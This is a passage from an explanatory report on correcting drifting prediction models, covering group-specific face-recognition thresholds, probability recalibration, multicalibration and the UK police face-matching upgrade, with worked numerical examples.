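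The police data come close to this favourable case. A threshold of 0.85 for Black women would cut their false alarm rate from 9.9 to 1.2 per cent and lower their hit rate only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent. A threshold of 0.75 for white men would raise their false alarm rate from zero to 1.6 per cent.

Separate thresholds can make a group more vulnerable to ageing. In the table's second row, group B's genuine scores are closer to B's threshold than group A's are to A's threshold. If everyone's genuine scores fell by 5 points, A's FNMR would rise from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent and B's from 11.5 to 24.2 per cent.

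Some developers adjust the scores instead of the threshold. They subtract the group's average impostor score, μ_g, and divide by its standard deviation, σ_g:

s′ = (s − μ_g) ÷ σ_g.

A score of 70 in group A and a score of 78 in group B both become 4, so a single threshold of 4 has the same effect as the two separate thresholds and is open to the same objections.

### Objections to group thresholds

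The law may forbid group-specific thresholds or score adjustments. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which affects hiring models. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids treating people less favourably because of their race or sex, and a good aim generally doesn't justify such treatment.

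Supporters of group-specific thresholds can reply that a single threshold also treats people unequally, since it exposes some groups to far more false matches. Whether a stricter threshold is "less favourable" depends on the use. In a police search, a stricter threshold for Black women protects innocent women in the gallery from false matches, but at a passport gate it makes more Black women queue for an officer. A court could reasonably reach different conclusions about the two uses.

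Applying a different threshold to each group also requires knowing which group a person belongs to, but the person in a CCTV image is unknown. The police could use the threshold for each candidate's group, since custody records include sex and ethnicity and the candidate is the person a false match would harm. However, 24 of the 401 volunteers in the laboratory's test described their ethnicity as mixed or other, so no threshold derived from the three main groups would clearly suit them.

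Setting a gate's threshold according to the document also encourages fraud, because it gives thieves a reason to steal documents from the group with the loosest threshold. Basing the threshold on the photograph's age has the advantage of avoiding race and sex, but it gives thieves a similar reason to steal passports with old photographs. In the example above, lowering group A's threshold from 70 to 65 for old photographs would make up for a 5-point loss from ageing, but it would also raise the FMR for those passports from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 4,300.

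FairCal, a method Salvador and colleagues published in 2022, sorts faces into clusters by their templates and calibrates the scores in each cluster separately. Nobody has to record or guess which group a person belongs to, such as their race, but a cluster may not match the group for which the model performs badly.

### Correcting predicted probabilities

Hospitals and lenders use a model's probabilities as well as its decisions, so they may need to correct the numbers themselves. The usual method applies the calibration line from the section on clinical models to each new prediction p:

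logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p).

The simplest version fixes b at 1 and chooses the intercept a so that the average corrected prediction equals the observed rate. By 2011, for example, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of death of 7.6 per cent for heart surgery patients, but 2.8 per cent died. An intercept of roughly −1.05 would correct this, turning a predicted risk of 20 per cent into 8 per cent.

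Updating the intercept alone is enough if everyone's risk has shifted by about the same amount on the log-odds scale. If the predictions have also become too extreme, the analyst has to estimate the slope b as well, by fitting a logistic regression to recent outcomes. This needs more data, including patients at both high and low predicted risk. If nearly everyone has a prediction close to 10 per cent, the data contain little information about the slope.

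Neither version changes the order in which the model ranks people, as long as b is positive. For a yes-or-no decision, recalibrating the model for everyone together therefore has the same effect as moving the global threshold. Recalibrating it separately for each group is equivalent to setting group thresholds, and a lawyer could object to it on the same grounds.

Group recalibration can still correct errors that general recalibration leaves in place. In the earlier example, a model predicted 10 per cent for two groups whose real rates were 9.5 and 14.5 per cent. The overall average was exactly right, so general recalibration would change nothing. If everyone's prediction is 10 per cent, separate intercepts of −0.06 and +0.42 correct both groups.

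A small group's estimated intercept can be badly wrong by chance. With 1,000 patients and an observed rate of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's risk runs from about 8 to 12 per cent. With 100 patients, it runs from about 5 to 18 per cent, and a correction based on so few could be worse than none. Analysts often compromise by keeping small groups' intercepts close to the overall one and letting them move away only as evidence accumulates. The mixed-effects models of face ageing treated people with few photographs in the same way.

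A model can give correct probabilities for two groups and still have different error rates for them. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of cases in a group of 1,000, and half the people it flags go on to have the outcome. If 100 people have the outcome, the model catches 60 and wrongly flags 60 of the other 900, or 6.7 per cent. If the outcome later becomes twice as common and those two rates stay the same, the model catches 120 and wrongly flags 120 of the other 800, or 15 per cent. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that two groups can't have the same error rates when the outcome is more common in one and an imperfect model's flags are equally reliable for both. An operator has to decide whether to keep the reliability of the flags or the error rates equal as the groups change.

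### Calibration for many overlapping groups

Recalibrating by sex and then by age can still leave every patient with the wrong predicted risk. Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone, and the four groups in the table are the same size.

| | Under 60 | Over 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Men | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people, but each combination is off by 5 points. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to deal with this problem. The analyst specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. A model f is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every band of predictions v,

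|average of y − f(x), for people in S with f(x) in v| ≤ α.

In other words, among women over 60 whose predicted risk is about 10 per cent, about 10 per cent should have the outcome, and the same should hold for every other group and risk band. In practice the analyst leaves out combinations of group and band with too few people. The guarantee covers only the groups the analyst lists, so the model in the table would pass if the list had women, men and the two age groups but not the combinations of sex and age.

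The basic algorithm is simple:

1. Sort the predictions into bands, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent.
2. For each group and band, compare the average prediction with the average outcome in labelled data.
3. If a gap exceeds α, add it to the predictions of everyone in that group and band.
4. Repeat until no gap exceeds α.

The process eventually ends, even though a correction for one group may disturb another that overlaps with it, because each correction reduces the average squared error by at least the share of people affected times the square of the gap. If every correction covers at least 1 per cent of people and closes a gap of at least 5 percentage points, each one removes at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. A model that starts with an average squared error of 0.1 therefore needs at most 4,000 corrections.

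The number of patients needed depends more on the size of the smallest group than on the number of groups. Measuring a risk near 10 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 patients for each combination of group and band. A Bonferroni correction raises this to about 3,400 for 500 combinations, and to only about 7,400 for five million. But if a group makes up 1 per cent of patients and a tenth of that group falls in a given band, finding 860 patients in that band requires a total of 860,000.

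A hospital with 20,000 suitable patients a year would need 43 years to collect that many, and the relation between features and outcomes would have changed long before then. Widening the margin to 5 points would reduce the wait to about seven years. A single hospital is therefore better off with a few large groups, while a national insurer could use many more. Both should test the corrected model on cases the algorithm has not used, because repeated corrections can fit chance differences.

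### What a new model can do

Recalibration can't help if the model has lost the information that distinguishes one case from another. In the earlier fraud example, suppose thieves start making small supermarket payments. Raising every score by the same amount would flag more payments of all kinds. The bank instead needs a model that has learned the new pattern.

Grother's two photographs of John Lennon show the same difference for faces. An algorithm that NEC submitted in 2014 gave the pair a score of 0.562. To accept the pair, an operator would have had to lower the threshold so far that one in 500 impostor comparisons also passed. The algorithms from 2024 and 2025 can match the pair without such a low threshold. One pair of photographs proves little, but the newer matcher tested on the Florida mugshots also handled old photographs much better than its predecessor.

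Grother recommends contracts that let operators update their software regularly. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the UK police database was still running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec said that later versions were more accurate and much less biased. This is a vendor's claim, but it means the 2025 test results can't be assumed to describe Cognitec's newest product.

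### Images, thresholds and tests

A new face recognition algorithm requires new templates, made from the original images. At 100 images a second, an operator could make 19 million in just over two days. Confirming that it still has the images, and the right to keep them, is harder. The UK inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted, so a force that upgrades without checking would create new templates for people who should no longer be in the gallery.

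A company that stored only templates, perhaps to protect its users' privacy, has to enrol everyone again when it replaces the algorithm. It could instead run both the old and new algorithms until people come back, but occasional users would then stay on the old one longest, and their templates are the most likely to be out of date.

The old threshold does not work with the new software. Paravision's 2025 algorithm gave the Lennon photographs a score of 0.4118, which is a strong match on its scale, whereas a higher score of 0.562 counted as a failure on NEC's. An operator who switched from NEC's algorithm to Paravision's and kept a threshold of 0.6 would reject a pair that the new software had matched.

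The operator also has to repeat the tests for each group, because an upgrade that improves the average can harm a minority:

| | Share of attempts | FNMR, old algorithm | FNMR, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Group B | 5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

This could happen if the developer trained the new algorithm on far more pictures of group A, or tuned it for the overall score that buyers compare. An operator can check before the switch by running both algorithms on the same attempts and counting the people only the new one rejects. Those people will see the upgrade as a new fault, even if their group's average has improved.

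The police database was upgraded in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before the upgrade, but that women still had more false positives than men and performance varied by race.

A different algorithm may also disadvantage different people. With the Innovatrics algorithm described earlier, false matches among Nigerian women became more common with age. With Cognitec's algorithm, people aged 42 to 76 had the lowest false alarm rate, 0.1 per cent at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties. The tests differ in many ways, but an operator using Cognitec's algorithm who assumed that old people were always most at risk would have monitored the wrong group.

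### The police replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in testing, the algorithm found everyone who was in the gallery and produced no false alarms in any group at every threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. This range leaves room for scores to fall with age before errors appear. In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office also promises to monitor the service's accuracy and evenness across groups in use.

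Despite the result of zero, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 1,300 if this test had about as many searches for people not in the gallery as the Cognitec one, which had 3,914. The real gallery is also about 100 times as large, which could raise the rate to about 8 per cent for an algorithm that compares a face with each gallery image separately. The risk is probably smaller here, because NIST found in 2019 that the false alarm rates of Idemia's search algorithms barely depended on gallery size. The images are a more serious concern. The dataset was similar to the one used for Cognitec, so good results on it are weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform on blurred stills and ten-year-old custody pictures.

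A highly accurate system can still have uneven error rates across groups. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, which found that the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

The Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use during 2026. Until then, the police could have kept the higher threshold, at least for searches where a false match would do the most harm.

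### Matching the repair to the change

The right repair depends on what has changed, and the cheapest one is sometimes enough.

| Slow change | Global threshold | Group thresholds | Recalibrated probabilities | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces age after enrolment | Fewer rejections, but more false matches for everyone | Limits the extra false matches to the ageing group | Little use for a yes-or-no gate | Often the best choice if new photographs are impractical |
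| Mix shift towards a badly served group | Restores the overall error rate, not the group's relative position | Can equalise one error rate, often at the expense of the other | Corrects that group's risks if done by group | Helps if its training data include enough of the group |
| Outcome becomes rarer or commoner for everyone | Restores the number of people flagged | Unnecessary | An intercept is usually enough | Unnecessary |
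| Outcome shift for particular kinds of case | Little help | Helps only if the cases belong to a known group | Multicalibration can help if the features identify them | Usually necessary |
| New cameras or record codes | A stopgap | A stopgap if the change affects groups differently | A stopgap | Necessary if the operator can't correct the data |

An operator should rule out a fault in the data before using any of these repairs. In its hospital example, the SHIFT study removed the detected decline by correcting how one variable was extracted. Retraining the model on the faulty records instead would have fitted it to the fault, and a later correction at the source could then have made its predictions worse.

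Repairs can also interfere with one another. Suppose a gate's operator lowers the threshold from 50 to 45 because genuine scores have fallen by 5 points, then installs better lighting that restores them. The FNMR drops to 0.6 per cent, but the FMR stays at 6.7 per cent instead of returning to the original 2.3 per cent. The gate appears to be working unusually well because the FNMR is low and the logs would barely show the higher FMR. The operator needs to reset the threshold after every repair that changes the scores.
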